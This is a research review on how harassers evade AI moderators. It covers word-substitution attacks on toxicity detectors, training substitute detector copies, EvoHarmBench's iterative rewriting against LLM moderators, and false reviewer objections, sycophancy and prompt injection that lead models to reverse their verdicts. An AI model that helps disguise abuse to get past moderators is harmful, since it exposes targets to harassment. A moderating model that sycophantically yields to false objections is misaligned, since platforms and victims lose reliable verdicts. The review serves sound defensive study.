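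The similarity score does not reliably predict these judgements. It was appropriately low for the paraphrases, averaging 0.54 for those aimed at Perspective. But TextFooler's texts averaged higher than DeepWordBug's, 0.87 against 0.79, even though slightly more of DeepWordBug's remained as hateful as the originals. People can often understand a misspelling that a sentence encoder handles badly. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), human judges agreed that altered texts kept their meaning only when the researchers raised the required similarity to 0.98. That study used a different encoder, so its threshold doesn't apply directly to HateBench.

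Changing one or two words can also reverse the message. In *TaeBench*, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2024) give an example in which "incompetent idiots" running Seattle became "capable geeks". They generated about 940,000 altered texts with 25 versions of such attacks and had people check a sample. About 89% of the sample was still toxic, and 80% read like something a person might have written.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, are more sceptical about word substitution. They showed film and service reviews to 378 people, who identified 60% of the altered ones as computer-altered. Participants mislabelled 28% of the altered reviews as positive or negative, compared with 11% of the originals. The error rate for TextFooler's reviews was much lower than average, at 14%. Awkward wording would ruin a fake review, but it matters less in harassment,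 because the target can feel attacked even if the sentence sounds unnatural.

None of these studies asked members of the targeted groups how the altered messages made them feel. A clumsy synonym may well hurt less than the word it replaces, even if a researcher labels both versions hateful.

### Labels from a language model

Becker and colleagues could not label their new dataset by hand, so they used GPT-5-mini. On 900 texts that they also labelled themselves, its labels differed from theirs 12% of the time, most often because it labelled a harmless text hateful. About a fifth of the texts it labelled hateful were not hateful according to the human labels.

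Some of the 120 new texts may therefore have been harmless before the attack, and getting those past Perspective corrected a false alarm. Requiring all three detectors to flag a text should have removed some of these, but not all, because detectors share weaknesses, such as flagging harmless texts that name a group. But the success rates on the new texts are within the range of those on the two human-labelled sets, so the labels are unlikely to explain the main result.

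The labels matter more for comparing detectors on unaltered text. OpenAI's newer model had the highest F1 on the new dataset, 0.89, but only 0.84 on the human-labelled one. Becker and colleagues suspect that it benefited because an OpenAI model supplied the new dataset's labels.

### Hundreds of attempts in a live conversation

A harasser speaking in a social VR room could not run this search aloud. If each attempt took three seconds, 139 attempts would take about seven minutes and 598 about half an hour. The target would hear every attempt, and the moderator would have flagged the first. The search program also needs a numerical score after each attempt, whereas a speaker learns at most that the platform has muted him. Misspellings would not help him either, because he would have to pronounce them.

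Short insults need fewer queries than HateBench reports, because its texts averaged 66 words and ranking the words in an eight-word insult takes only eight queries. The paraphrase attack needed only 18 queries on the new texts, but its rewrites were often no longer abusive. It used a small, old language model, and *EvoHarmBench* tests much stronger ones.

A harasser who can query the same detector outside the room can also find wording that passes beforehand, then memorise it or share it with others. The search took between two and ten minutes per text at Perspective's free limit of one request per second. Hosseini and colleagues could usually reuse an altered spelling in other phrases, but neither HateBench study tested whether synonyms can be reused in the same way.

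### Practising on a copy

With a substitute model, the attacker can search for effective word changes without querying the real detector. Shen and colleagues sent about 5,800 texts from their dataset to each detector and fine-tuned a small language model to reproduce its outputs. The better copy of Perspective matched the original on 95.5% of held-out texts. They ran TextFooler against the copy, which took about three seconds per message, and sent only the finished message to the real detector.

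This worked less often than attacking the detector directly, but still too often for a platform to ignore. 38% or 47% of the messages got past Perspective, depending on the copy used, and 25% or 33% got past OpenAI's older model. Becker and colleagues found similar rates across three sets of texts, with 33% to 43% passing Perspective and 22% to 40% passing OpenAI's newer model.

A harasser who can test messages on a copy of the detector needs to speak only once in the room, which weakens the objection that nobody can make hundreds of attempts in conversation. He still needs the detector's answers to train the copy, and if the moderator processes only live speech, he can't quietly collect thousands of them. A copy trained on fewer answers is worse but still useful. When Shen and colleagues trained the copy on only 100 texts, the share of messages that passed TweetHate fell from 50% to 23%.

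Kurita and colleagues built their attack from public data alone, so an attacker may not need any answers from the target detector. Zhu and colleagues took this approach on a larger scale. They attacked three classifiers they had trained on public data, filtered out most of the failures, and tried the remaining texts on other systems.

OpenAI's older model missed 22% of the altered Wikipedia comments and 36% of the altered tweets. Llama Guard, a language model fine-tuned to recognise unsafe text, missed 77% of the comments and 67% of the tweets. NeMo Guardrails missed only 9% and 7%. In this test it prompted GPT-3.5 for a verdict, so it came closest to a generative moderator. These figures include texts that the systems would have missed even unaltered.

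GPT-3.5's low miss rate came with many false positives. It wrongly flagged 60% of the harmless comments and 50% of the harmless tweets that the researchers had altered so that their own classifiers would flag them. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so these numbers are a poor guide to current models, but they do suggest that wording chosen to fool a classifier works less well on a prompted language model.

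### Limiting queries and retraining the detector

Shen and colleagues suggest watching for runs of very similar queries. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed this defence for classifiers in general, using a second model to compare each query with earlier ones. It also described a way to disguise the queries. *Blacklight* (2020) warns that a persistent attacker can spread queries over several accounts, and *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) adds that an attacker can adjust the size of each change to stay below the similarity threshold.

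Harmless queries can resemble one another too. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of successive stills from a security camera. Someone who greets each new arrival in a social VR room with the same words might look just as suspicious.

Limiting the number of queries is simpler and slows down a direct attack. Shen and colleagues, who evidently had a higher quota, needed between 15 and 57 seconds per text for the searches that took Becker and colleagues minutes. Copying the detector is harder to prevent this way, because even at one request per second an attacker can collect 5,800 answers in under 100 minutes and then needs no more queries. Refusing to give outsiders any scores would protect the detector better, although it would not stop attacks prepared on public data.

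The main alternative is adversarial training, in which the developer adds altered texts with the correct labels to the training data. Zhu and colleagues reduced one small classifier's miss rate on altered abuse from 75% to 15% with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary comments. But its false positive rate on altered harmless texts rose from 56% to 75%. Adding an equal number of altered harmless texts to the training data lowered that rate to 53% and left the miss rate at 16%. If all the altered texts in the training data are abusive, the classifier may learn to treat the alterations as a sign of abuse.

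Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, tried to repair classifiers without retraining them. They looked for the attention heads that word substitutions exploit, which are components a language model uses to relate words. Switching off one head in a classifier trained on Wikipedia comments corrected its verdict on about 70% of the altered texts that had fooled it. However, at least three quarters of those texts were harmless comments that the attack had made look toxic, so the repair may mostly have removed false alarms. It also cut the classifier's accuracy on a balanced set of unaltered comments from 80% to 68%. On a collection of subtler hate speech, retraining with extra data worked better.

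Both studies tested the repaired classifiers on texts altered to fool earlier ones. A determined attacker would run the search again on the repaired version. Becker and colleagues ran a new search against OpenAI's newer model, and even the least successful attack got 71% of the original texts past it.

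## EvoHarmBench: repeated rewriting against current language models

The HateBench programs changed a message word by word and needed a numerical score after each change. A person whose post has been blocked is more likely to rewrite the whole sentence and try again. *EvoHarmBench*, published in August 2026 by researchers at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, automated this kind of rewriting and tested it against seven leading language models. Each model acted as a generative moderator, applying written rules and returning a verdict of "block" or "pass". This is the closest anyone has come to testing whether users can evade such a moderator in text.

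### Posts that had escaped once already

The researchers collected 5,002 posts from Chinese shopping, social media and local-services platforms. Every post had got past the platform's own moderation before another user reported it, and a language model had flagged it as deliberately disguised. For each post, two of five professional moderators independently recorded what kind of harm it contained, what it meant in plain words and how its writer had disguised it, and a third checked the result.

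The posts fall into five categories of about 1,000 each: abuse, pornography, gambling and fraud, spam, and advertising that lures readers to another site or account. Only the abuse resembles harassment in social VR. Software sorted the posts into 229 groups of 5 to 25, each made up of posts with similar meanings and disguises, and 42 of these groups were abusive.

Real disguises are better test material than invented ones, but these had all evaded a moderator before the experiment began. A model's miss rate on them is therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary abuse it would miss.

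### One round of rewriting

For each group, a language model starts with a general method of disguise and applies it to every post. The moderator under test classifies each rewritten post and gives a short reason. The language model then compares each rewritten post with the original, judges whether the harm is still there, and rates from 1 to 5 how easily a person could recover the meaning. It uses the verdicts, reasons and ratings to work out whether the moderator detected the harm despite the disguise or the disguise obscured the meaning. It then proposes a revised method, which the system keeps only if it scores higher on the same posts. This cycle runs for twelve rounds. In the main experiment, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp did all the rewriting, comparing and revising.

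A method's score is the average of b × c over the posts in the group. For each post, b is 1 if the moderator passes the rewritten version and 0 if it blocks it, and c is the rating converted to a scale from 0 to 1, so a rating of 3 becomes 0.5. For example, if the moderator blocks the first of four posts and passes the other three, which have ratings of 5, 3 and 2, the score is (0 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 4, or about 0.44.

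The reported attack success rate is simpler. It is a form of the stricter count, in which a rewritten post succeeds if the moderator passes it and c is at least 0.5. Two of the four posts in the example qualify, so the rate is 50%. The post with a rating of 2 doesn't count because the disguise hides too much of the harm.

### Results for seven leading models

As a baseline, the researchers gave each moderator the 5,002 original posts with the same instructions. The table compares this baseline with the success rate after twelve rounds.

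| Moderator | Missed before rewriting | Success after twelve rounds | Success on abuse only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% | 46.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% | 57.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% | 48.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% | 62.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% | 73.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% | 71.1% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% | 78.6% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% | 62.5% |

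On average, the moderators missed 38.4% of the posts before rewriting and 80.3% afterward. The success rate of evasion rose quickly in the early rounds and then levelled off, so an evader would not need all twelve rounds to get most of the benefit. Even in one group of posts promoting gambling platforms, where the seven moderators flagged every post at first, they missed 86% after rewriting.

Abuse was the hardest category to disguise, with an average evasion rate of 62.5%. GPT-5.5 caught the most rewritten abuse but still missed 46.8% of it. EvoHarmBench reports the miss rate before rewriting only for all five categories combined, so we can't tell from the published figures how much of the 62.5% is due to the rewriting.

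Rewriting probably works less well for abuse because an insult loses much of its force if the target has to decipher it. An advertisement can still succeed if a few interested readers take the time to work out an account name.

### Would people still understand the posts?

To check the automatic ratings, annotators read 438 rewritten posts that had passed a moderator and judged whether each still conveyed the original harm. They found that harm in 228 of the 272 posts the rating model had accepted (84%), but also in 128 of the 166 it had rejected (77%). The rating model was therefore not very good at distinguishing posts that kept the original harm from those that did not.

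EvoHarmBench concludes that its success rate is a conservative lower bound, because the rating model rejected many posts that people still found harmful. That depends on how many of the failures were rejected posts and how many were posts the moderator had blocked. If the two percentages hold for the seven leading models, the true average is between about two-thirds and a little over four-fifths, far above 38.4%.

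The ratings could also be too generous in a way this check may not have caught. The rating model was given the original post, which makes a disguised version much easier to understand. Someone who receives an abusive message sees only the disguised version, and might not understand some of the versions counted as successes.

### Lenient instructions and a willing rewriter

The moderators' instructions favoured evaders. To spare ordinary users, they told the models to pass a post when the evidence was insufficient, and in the abuse category they required clear evidence of an attack. HarassGuard's prompt similarly tells the model to choose "benign" when uncertain. Under rules like these, a disguise succeeds if it weakens the evidence enough to leave the model uncertain.

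EvoHarmBench notes that the same instructions applied before and after the rewriting, so leniency can't explain the whole increase. But it didn't test stricter instructions, which might have lowered both figures. The test also included no harmless posts, so it couldn't measure a false positive rate. A platform that wanted to catch more of the rewritten posts couldn't tell from this study how many innocent users it would block.

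The choice of rewriting model mattered even more. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the moderator, success fell from 73.0% to 39.9% when Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, replaced DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as the rewriter. Gemini had missed 37.1% of the posts before any rewriting, so twelve rounds with Qwen3-32B added only 2.8 percentage points. With GPT-5.5 as the rewriter, success was only 12.3%, and on abuse it was 1.2%. For 79% of the requests, GPT-5.5 refused, gave a warning or wrote something harmless instead.

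Some of this gap may come from the ratings, because the replacement model also took over judging whether the meaning had survived. Still, a harasser who wants this help needs a model that is both capable and cooperative. EvoHarmBench used DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp partly because it objected less than the leading models.

People can also disguise posts themselves, and human evaders presumably wrote all 5,002 original posts. The leading models missed more than a third of these, although the people who wrote them had been trying to fool a different moderator.

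The exact percentages may also differ for other languages and newer models. All the posts are in Chinese, which offers disguises that English lacks, and developers have released stronger models since the experiment. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted better than the other four, so newer models may resist better still, but none of the seven came close to withstanding the full twelve rounds.

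### What feedback is worth

Evasion took more attempts than the twelve rounds suggest, because each round tested a group of about 22 posts on average. The system therefore received roughly 260 verdicts while developing one method of disguise. Each verdict included the moderator's reason, which could reveal which part of the message had led to its detection. This is far more informative than the hash signs in Kaushik and Hasan's study, or even a notice that names the broken rule. The researchers did not repeat the experiment without the reasons, so how much the explanations helped is unknown.

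The system also chose each method by its results on the same posts used for the final score. A chosen method may suit those posts particularly well and work less often on new ones from the same group.

A further experiment gives some idea of how much the evader gains from the moderator's own feedback. The researchers took 1,000 posts that the system had rewritten against one model and showed the final versions, unchanged, to another. They did this for every pairing of GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Between 49% and 55% of the posts passed the new moderator with their harm still recognisable.

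GPT-5.5, for example, missed 32% of the original posts, 49% to 53% of those rewritten against one of the other two models, and 73% of those rewritten against GPT-5.5 itself. The pattern was similar for Claude and Gemini. Rewriting against a different model thus accounted for roughly 40 to 50% of the increase, and the rest required feedback from the moderator under attack. This comparison is rough because the transfer test used only a sample of the posts.

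Hiding verdicts and limiting attempts would not stop a harasser from practising at home on a commercial language model. The HateBench attackers first had to train a copy of the detector, but here an unrelated model worked as a stand-in without that step. However, all three moderators had the same instructions. A platform with its own unpublished rules might be harder to practise for, but the experiment did not test this.

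### Fine-tuning on fixed examples

The researchers did not train any of the seven leading models specifically for this task. A platform could fine-tune its moderator on posts its staff have already labelled, which might make it harder to fool.

The researchers fine-tuned three small models on 5,000 posts from a working moderation platform. Experts had labelled half of the posts harmful and half harmless, and the posts covered the same five categories as the test. The system then ran its twelve rounds against each model with and without this training.

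| Small model | Success before fine-tuning | Success after fine-tuning | Abuse only, before | Abuse only, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 92.2% | 89.1% | 98.3% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.2% | 91.4% | 93.2% | 92.5% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 90.6% | 92.5% | 96.8% | 97.0% |

Fine-tuning helped one model slightly and made no useful difference to the other two. The only substantial gain was on pornography, where attack success against Qwen3-4B fell from 98.6% to 79.0%. Attack success against DeepSeek-V2-Lite on spam rose from 72.3% to 84.4%.

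This is the most direct evidence on whether users can evade a moderator trained to catch them, but it has gaps. EvoHarmBench reports no miss rates for the small models on the original posts, so it isn't clear how much the training improved ordinary detection. The models were also trained to answer only yes or no but tested on answers that included a reason, so some of what they learned may not have carried over. No leading model was fine-tuned. The result supports the fairly narrow conclusion that training on a few thousand labelled posts does not protect a small model from an evader who keeps adapting.

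There is good reason to expect this, because fine-tuning encourages a model to use whatever distinguishes the harmful examples from the harmless ones. If certain words or spellings are enough, fine-tuning does little to make the model learn anything more general. An evader can then avoid those words and spellings. They can also keep trying new forms until they find one the examples did not include, while the trained model stays the same.

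Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *ContiGuard*, showed the first part of this on English comments. They altered the comments in nine ways, including inserting symbols, removing letters, using abbreviations and surrounding the abuse with distracting text. They fine-tuned a separate BERT classifier on each kind of alteration and tested it on all nine. Each classifier did well on the kind it had trained on, but accuracy dropped on almost all the others, often to the level of guessing.

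A change of dataset can have the same effect. In *Harder to Defend*, Kang, Lu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a Chinese collection of offensive comments. The model correctly classified 94% of test comments from that collection but only 51% from a second collection, which focuses on altered wording. Two-thirds of the comments in each test were toxic, so a model that flagged every comment would have scored 67%.

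*Harder to Defend* also gives evidence that moderators should worry much more about paraphrase than about character obfuscation. The researchers trained a language model to write abusive replies, then rewarded it for expressing the abuse more indirectly. Seven detectors, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and two commercial moderation services, missed an average of 59.5% of the first set of replies and 68.4% of the more indirect ones. Altering characters as well raised the average only to 69.5%.

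The generator in that study received feedback from GPT-4o-mini, an older model, and never from the seven detectors, so this is another case of evasion carrying over from one model to others. Even before any rewriting, the detectors missed between 52% and 60% of the toxic comments in five public collections, which suggests that their threshold for toxicity was higher than that of the people who labelled the comments.

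### Training on disguised abuse

If ordinary examples are not enough, a developer can train the moderator on disguised ones. An Alibaba team that shares members with EvoHarmBench's did this on a large scale in *Yuvion LLM* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The team first trained the open-weight model Qwen3-32B further on moderation policies and examples of evasion. They then fine-tuned it on a mix of plain and disguised harmful posts, and finally used reinforcement learning to reward correct and well-founded verdicts.

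The team tested the trained model with automated rewriting in the same five categories. Its measure multiplies the share of rewritten posts that pass by a score for how well they keep their meaning. Lower is better, and the figures are not comparable with EvoHarmBench's success rates. Across all categories, the training lowered the figure from 27.7% to 20.6%, slightly below GPT-5.4's 22.3%. The largest improvement was on pornography, from 35.3% to 16.8%.

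The training helped much less with abuse, where the figure fell only from 17.5% to 16.7%. The figure for GPT-5.4, which did not have this training, was 10.7%. A platform worried about harassment might therefore gain more from choosing a stronger general model than from this kind of specialised training. A smaller version of Yuvion improved more on abuse, from 25.6% to 21.3%, but it started from a worse position.

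Yuvion's false positive rate on harmless chatbot requests fell from 2.9% to 0.2%, so its gains did not come from flagging everything. Such requests are, however, easier to recognise as harmless than heated conversation is. The same people built the model and the test, and they acknowledge that forms of evasion outside the training data may still succeed. EvoHarmBench did not include Yuvion among its moderators. *Yuvion VL* (2026) extends the approach to a vision-language model trained on disguised images as well as text. Its developers report that it scores an average of 9.9 points higher on safety tasks than open models of similar size.

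Kang, Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the abuse they had generated. It averaged 92.0% accuracy on the five public collections, compared with 90.8% for the same model trained on a mixture of those collections. The gain is small, and they did not test the new detector against a generator that could adapt to it.

A moderator can also keep learning as new disguises appear. *ContiGuard* trains a detector on one kind of alteration after another. A language model first writes down what an altered comment might mean and any signs of toxicity, and the detector uses these notes along with the comment. The training also includes a few stored examples of earlier alterations, because learning a new kind tends to erase what a detector has learned about the old ones.

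After training on all nine kinds of alteration, *ContiGuard* averaged 86.5% accuracy. Perspective, which had not trained on them, scored 64.7%. Simply training on the nine kinds in turn gave 78.3%, and training on all of them at once gave 85.9%. Most of the advantage over Perspective therefore came from having seen examples of every kind. Someone still has to notice each new kind of alteration and label examples before the detector can learn it.

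How quickly this happens determines how long a new disguise works. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system that updates a chatbot safety filter. Once staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples, language models generate about 4,000 training texts. Half are harmless, and when the threat is a new disguise, the harmless texts use it too. The updated filter is ready in 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work, and over two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. A social VR platform that could do the same would stop a popular disguise from working for long. The first users to try it would still get through, and so would anyone whose disguise was too rare to supply 30 examples.

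Developers can also try to find disguises before users do by training a moderator and an automated attacker against each other. Research on AI systems other than moderators is somewhat encouraging. In *GPT-Red* (2026), training against an attacker that was also learning made language models more robust than training against a fixed one. But in *FORK* (2026), which applied a similar idea to safeguards for AI agents, most of the improvement came in the early rounds, and attacks then kept succeeding about 33% to 38% of the time.

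## Rebuttal attacks: persuading a language model to reverse its verdict

Besides disguising abuse, a user can try to persuade a generative moderator to reverse its verdict. This can work because a model that uses context to judge a remark can also be misled by false context. The user can also try prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions in text it should only evaluate.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that current language models enforce no boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. Both are text from which the model predicts what comes next. Instructions may not have to be written, and *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models* examines instructions hidden in sound. A vision-language moderator might also pick up writing visible in a virtual scene.

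Orders and arguments need different defences. A platform never wants its moderator to follow a user's orders, but it often wants to consider the user's arguments, because some flagged users really were joking or quoting someone else.

### Objections from a reviewer who does not exist

In some moderation systems, a model judges a post, a human reviewer agrees or objects, and the model judges again. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the objection is false in *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*. They used English text from the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), which contains social media posts involving stereotypes and social biases, and the Implicit Hate Corpus (IHC), which concentrates on hate that depends on context.

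Each model first labelled a post "hateful" or "normal". It then received the post again with its own label and a message claiming that a trained human annotator had chosen the opposite label, and gave a second verdict.

There were four kinds of objection. A direct objection only states the opposite label. A rationale objection adds a reason specific to the post, for example that a hostile remark was humour. A boundary objection adds a general rule that moves the line between hateful and harmless. A combined objection adds both. Linguists designed the rules. GPT-5.1 wrote the reasons, and people checked that they were plausible.

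The objections were of two kinds. "Whitewashing" means excusing a hateful post under a rule that counts only clear, intentional attacks as hate. "Smearing" means condemning a harmless post under a rule that also counts hints, stereotypes and mockery.

An objection in either direction leaves the post unchanged. Disguising an insult may weaken it, but after a successful objection the target still sees the original, so the loose and strict counts of attack success are the same.

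### Results in both directions

The table shows accuracy on SBIC before any objection and after the kind of objection that lowered it most. Accuracy on hateful posts is the moderator's recall, and accuracy on harmless posts is 100% minus its false positive rate.

| Model | Hateful posts, before | Hateful posts, after | Harmless posts, before | Harmless posts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.7% | 56.1% | 90.1% | 70.6% |
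| Gemini 2.5 | 89.3% | 53.8% | 80.2% | 33.6% |
| Claude 4.5 | 82.5% | 34.1% | 88.7% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.2% | 38.1% | 66.6% | 6.4% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 65.0% | 59.8% | 91.5% | 30.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.1% | 0.6% | 70.9% | 7.5% |

Higher recall before the attacks did not mean greater resistance to them. Gemini 2.5 had the highest recall at first but lost about 36 percentage points, mostly to the changed rule. Gemma4-E4B lost only five points, but it had missed 35% of the hateful posts to begin with. Its five-point loss also depends on the method of counting, because the recall of 59.8% after the attacks treats every post that Gemma misjudged at first as still wrong. Elsewhere the study gives 64.2% for the same test, presumably because that figure credits posts Gemma got right the second time.

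Larger models did not resist objections better either. Lu and colleagues compared three sizes of Qwen3.5. Before any objection, accuracy on SBIC rose from 64.8% for the smallest model to 78.8% for the largest. After the combined objection, it was 42.6% for the smallest and 19.6% for the largest. The smallest model scored higher after the objection mainly because it labelled most posts hateful regardless of their content.

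Most models were more easily persuaded to condemn harmless posts than to excuse hateful ones. On IHC, the combined objection reduced the accuracy of the four models in the main experiment (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5, Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-E4B) by an average of 70% on harmless posts and 23% on hateful ones. Hateful posts often contain clear signs of hostility that support the original verdict, whereas harmless posts contain little that could disprove a hidden meaning. On SBIC, however, GPT-5.1 lost slightly more accuracy on hateful posts than on harmless ones, and Llama-3.1-8B excused nearly every hateful post.

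A first objection also had a lasting effect. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-8B became even less accurate after a second objection of a different kind. A neutral request to reconsider did not restore the original verdicts, and GPT-5.1 did worse after it.

Honest objections also changed the models' verdicts. Lu and colleagues repeated the exercise on Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-E4B with the reviewer arguing for the correct label. Across both datasets and all four kinds of objection, false objections lowered accuracy by an average of 26 points and honest ones raised it by 15. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on SBIC was 97% with honest combined objections and 22% with false ones. The models mostly followed the reviewer, so a platform that lets a reviewer reopen verdicts will get verdicts about as accurate as the reviewer's own.

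### What the defences recovered

Lu and colleagues tried three defences against the combined objection. The first added another reviewer's message, arguing for the correct label, before the false message. The second and third were instructions given after the model revised its verdict. The second told the model to check its label again and ignore any instructions in the reviewer's message, and the third told it to set the reviewer's opinion aside and judge the post afresh. The results below are for SBIC and use the more generous count for Gemma.

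| Condition | Qwen3-8B, hateful | Qwen3-8B, harmless | Gemma4-E4B, hateful | Gemma4-E4B, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the objection | 85.2% | 66.6% | 65.0% | 91.5% |
| After the objection | 38.1% | 6.4% | 64.2% | 30.4% |
| With a counter-objection | 99.8% | 7.6% | 98.7% | 24.2% |
| Told to check again | 35.4% | 21.1% | 64.8% | 35.1% |
| Told to judge afresh | 41.6% | 47.0% | 64.8% | 34.3% |

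The counter-objection appeared to restore correct verdicts on hateful posts because the models chose "hateful" almost whenever the two reviewers disagreed. A moderator with this bias would reject a harasser's excuse, but it would also usually uphold a false accusation. The test also required someone to know the correct label in advance, and a platform that already knew it wouldn't need the model's verdict.

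Telling Qwen3-8B to judge afresh recovered about two-thirds of what it had lost on harmless posts but very little on hateful ones. Neither instruction helped Gemma much. Lu and colleagues also report that prompting models to reason explicitly reduced the effect without removing it, but give no separate figures.

Fine-tuning worked far better. After training on examples of the same exercise, Qwen3-8B scored 84.6% on SBIC under the combined objection, up from 22.3%, and Llama-3.1-8B rose from 4.2% to 86.2%. But fine-tuning hardly helped in EvoHarmBench, probably because its rewriter kept generating new disguises, while these objections followed fixed templates that a model can learn to disregard. Nobody revised the objections to fool the fine-tuned models. The study doesn't report whether those models still accepted honest corrections. A moderator that ignored all objections would pass this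 test but be useless for appeals.

Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more injection attacks left AI agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times.

### Users without a reviewer's standing

Ordinary users in social VR cannot send the moderator a message that the platform's software attributes to a trained reviewer. They can appeal against a sanction, report someone else, or ask friends to back up their story. If the moderator holds conversations, as Safe Guard does, users can also argue with it directly. Lu and colleagues did not test whether their objections would have worked if they had come from someone with less authority.

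Research on sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user, suggests that some models would reverse their verdicts. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked eleven commercial models for moral verdicts on 240 short first-person stories. A user with no special standing then expressed the opposite opinion fairly confidently and asked again. To isolate the effect of that opinion, the researchers also repeated the question without it and subtracted the verdict changes that still occurred.

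GPT-5-mini's verdicts shifted by 38 percentage points and Sonnet 5's by 26, but Opus 5's did not change. A platform can therefore avoid much of the problem by choosing its model carefully. But it would have to test the model with the kind of pressure it expects, because the models that changed their verdicts in response to an opposing opinion were often not the ones that did so when a user merely disputed the answer. Sonnet 4.6's verdicts shifted by only 3 points in response to an opposing opinion, but by 15 when a user disputed the answer.

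Across ten of the models, the opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on borderline stories, where a model's repeated answers were divided, than on stories where they all agreed. The models were not making moderation decisions, but harassment in social VR also produces many borderline cases, such as rough banter between people who may or may not be friends. Lu and colleagues also noticed that posts whose label changed only after a specific reason was given were often short or ambiguous, and a few seconds of transcribed speech can easily be both.

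One of the whitewashing arguments is that a hostile-looking remark is harmless in-group language, and sometimes this is true. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) audits how language models handle slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed, and examines whether prompts can steer the models to take this use into account. A moderator trained to always reject the in-group explanation would punish some of the people it should protect.

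How a challenge is presented also affects whether a model changes its answer. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, gave eight older models multiple-choice questions and then challenged their answers with another model's reasoning. GPT-4.1 abandoned 23.5% of its correct answers when the challenge came as a user's follow-up, compared with 13.4% when it judged both answers side by side. Seven of the eight models yielded less side by side. The most persuasive challenge was a user asserting a different answer without any reasoning, which the models adopted 84.5% of the time on average, compared with 56.1% for a full argument.

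A moderator that discusses its verdicts with the people it judges may be easy to persuade. If a confident denial works as well as a clever argument, a harasser needs only the denial, and he can try again in the next conversation. Memory may increase the risk, since *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that earlier interaction with a user often makes a model more agreeable. A moderator that mutes someone without inviting a reply avoids most of this risk, although it still processes any excuse he includes in the original remark.

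Appeals are the closest match to the experiment by Lu and colleagues, because someone argues against an existing verdict. Meta announced in March 2026 that AI would take a larger part in banning accounts and handling appeals (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*). If a social VR platform did the same, a banned harasser could take time to write an objection and test it on a commercial model before submitting it. Friends could add statements that each gave a different reason, much like the second objection in the experiment, which lowered accuracy further.

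### False reports against victims

A harasser can also accuse his target first. *Reporting, Reviewing, and Responding to Harassment on Twitter* described the "false flagger" in 2015, someone who falsely reports an account for harassment to silence it. Such a report has the same aim as smearing, the direction in which most models were easier to persuade. The comparison is imperfect because a report usually arrives before the moderator has reached a verdict, so the model has no earlier answer to reverse.

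In social VR, the accused may well have said something that sounds bad out of context. If a woman shouts at a man to get away from her, he can report her with a recording that sounds hostile, and a moderator that works from transcripts cannot detect that he kept reaching for her body. Her words are real, so he only has to invent a reason for them. If his friends were in the room, they can send matching reports.

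How often this happens is unclear. In *Report Function Abuse*, a 2020 forum post, a VRChat user called Joy blamed mass reports for a month-long ban, but this was a guess because VRChat had not shown the evidence behind its decision. VRChat Wiki's *Community Labs* page describes the company's checks for invalid reports as tested and effective but gives no results. VRChat's notices about successful reports reassure honest reporters, but dishonest reporters can also use them to learn what worked.

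Asking for evidence makes false reports harder to file. *How to report a user*, the guidance for Furality's events in VRChat, asks for video with little cut out, because cuts can remove context. It also discourages people from reporting the same user repeatedly or as a group. But strict requirements also discourage victims from reporting. In *Enabling Developers, Protecting Users* (2024), participants had reported only 16 of 35 cases of harassment in VR, and one reason for not reporting was a lack of evidence.

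A platform can reduce this conflict by using a report only to decide which recording to examine. The moderator would judge the recording under the ordinary rules without reading the reporter's explanation. A victim would need to supply only a time and place, provided the platform had kept a recording, and a false accusation would not itself affect the verdict. But the moderator would miss true context that only the victim could provide, such as that the man had followed her from another room.

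### Separating evidence from instructions

Developers can try to prevent prompt injection by marking the platform's rules as instructions and everything from users as evidence. They can put user text between special markers, label its source, and tell the model not to obey it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends these measures as good practice but cautions that they create no hard security boundary. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in current architectures, which represent instructions and data in the same mathematical space.

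Imperfect prevention can still be useful. OpenAI wrote in *GPT-Red* (July 2026) that its latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests, and it saw this as a reason to build a stronger attacker. A developer can also train a model to follow instructions from only one of two separate input channels, although *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) notes that this is difficult for anyone who rents a closed model and cannot retrain it.

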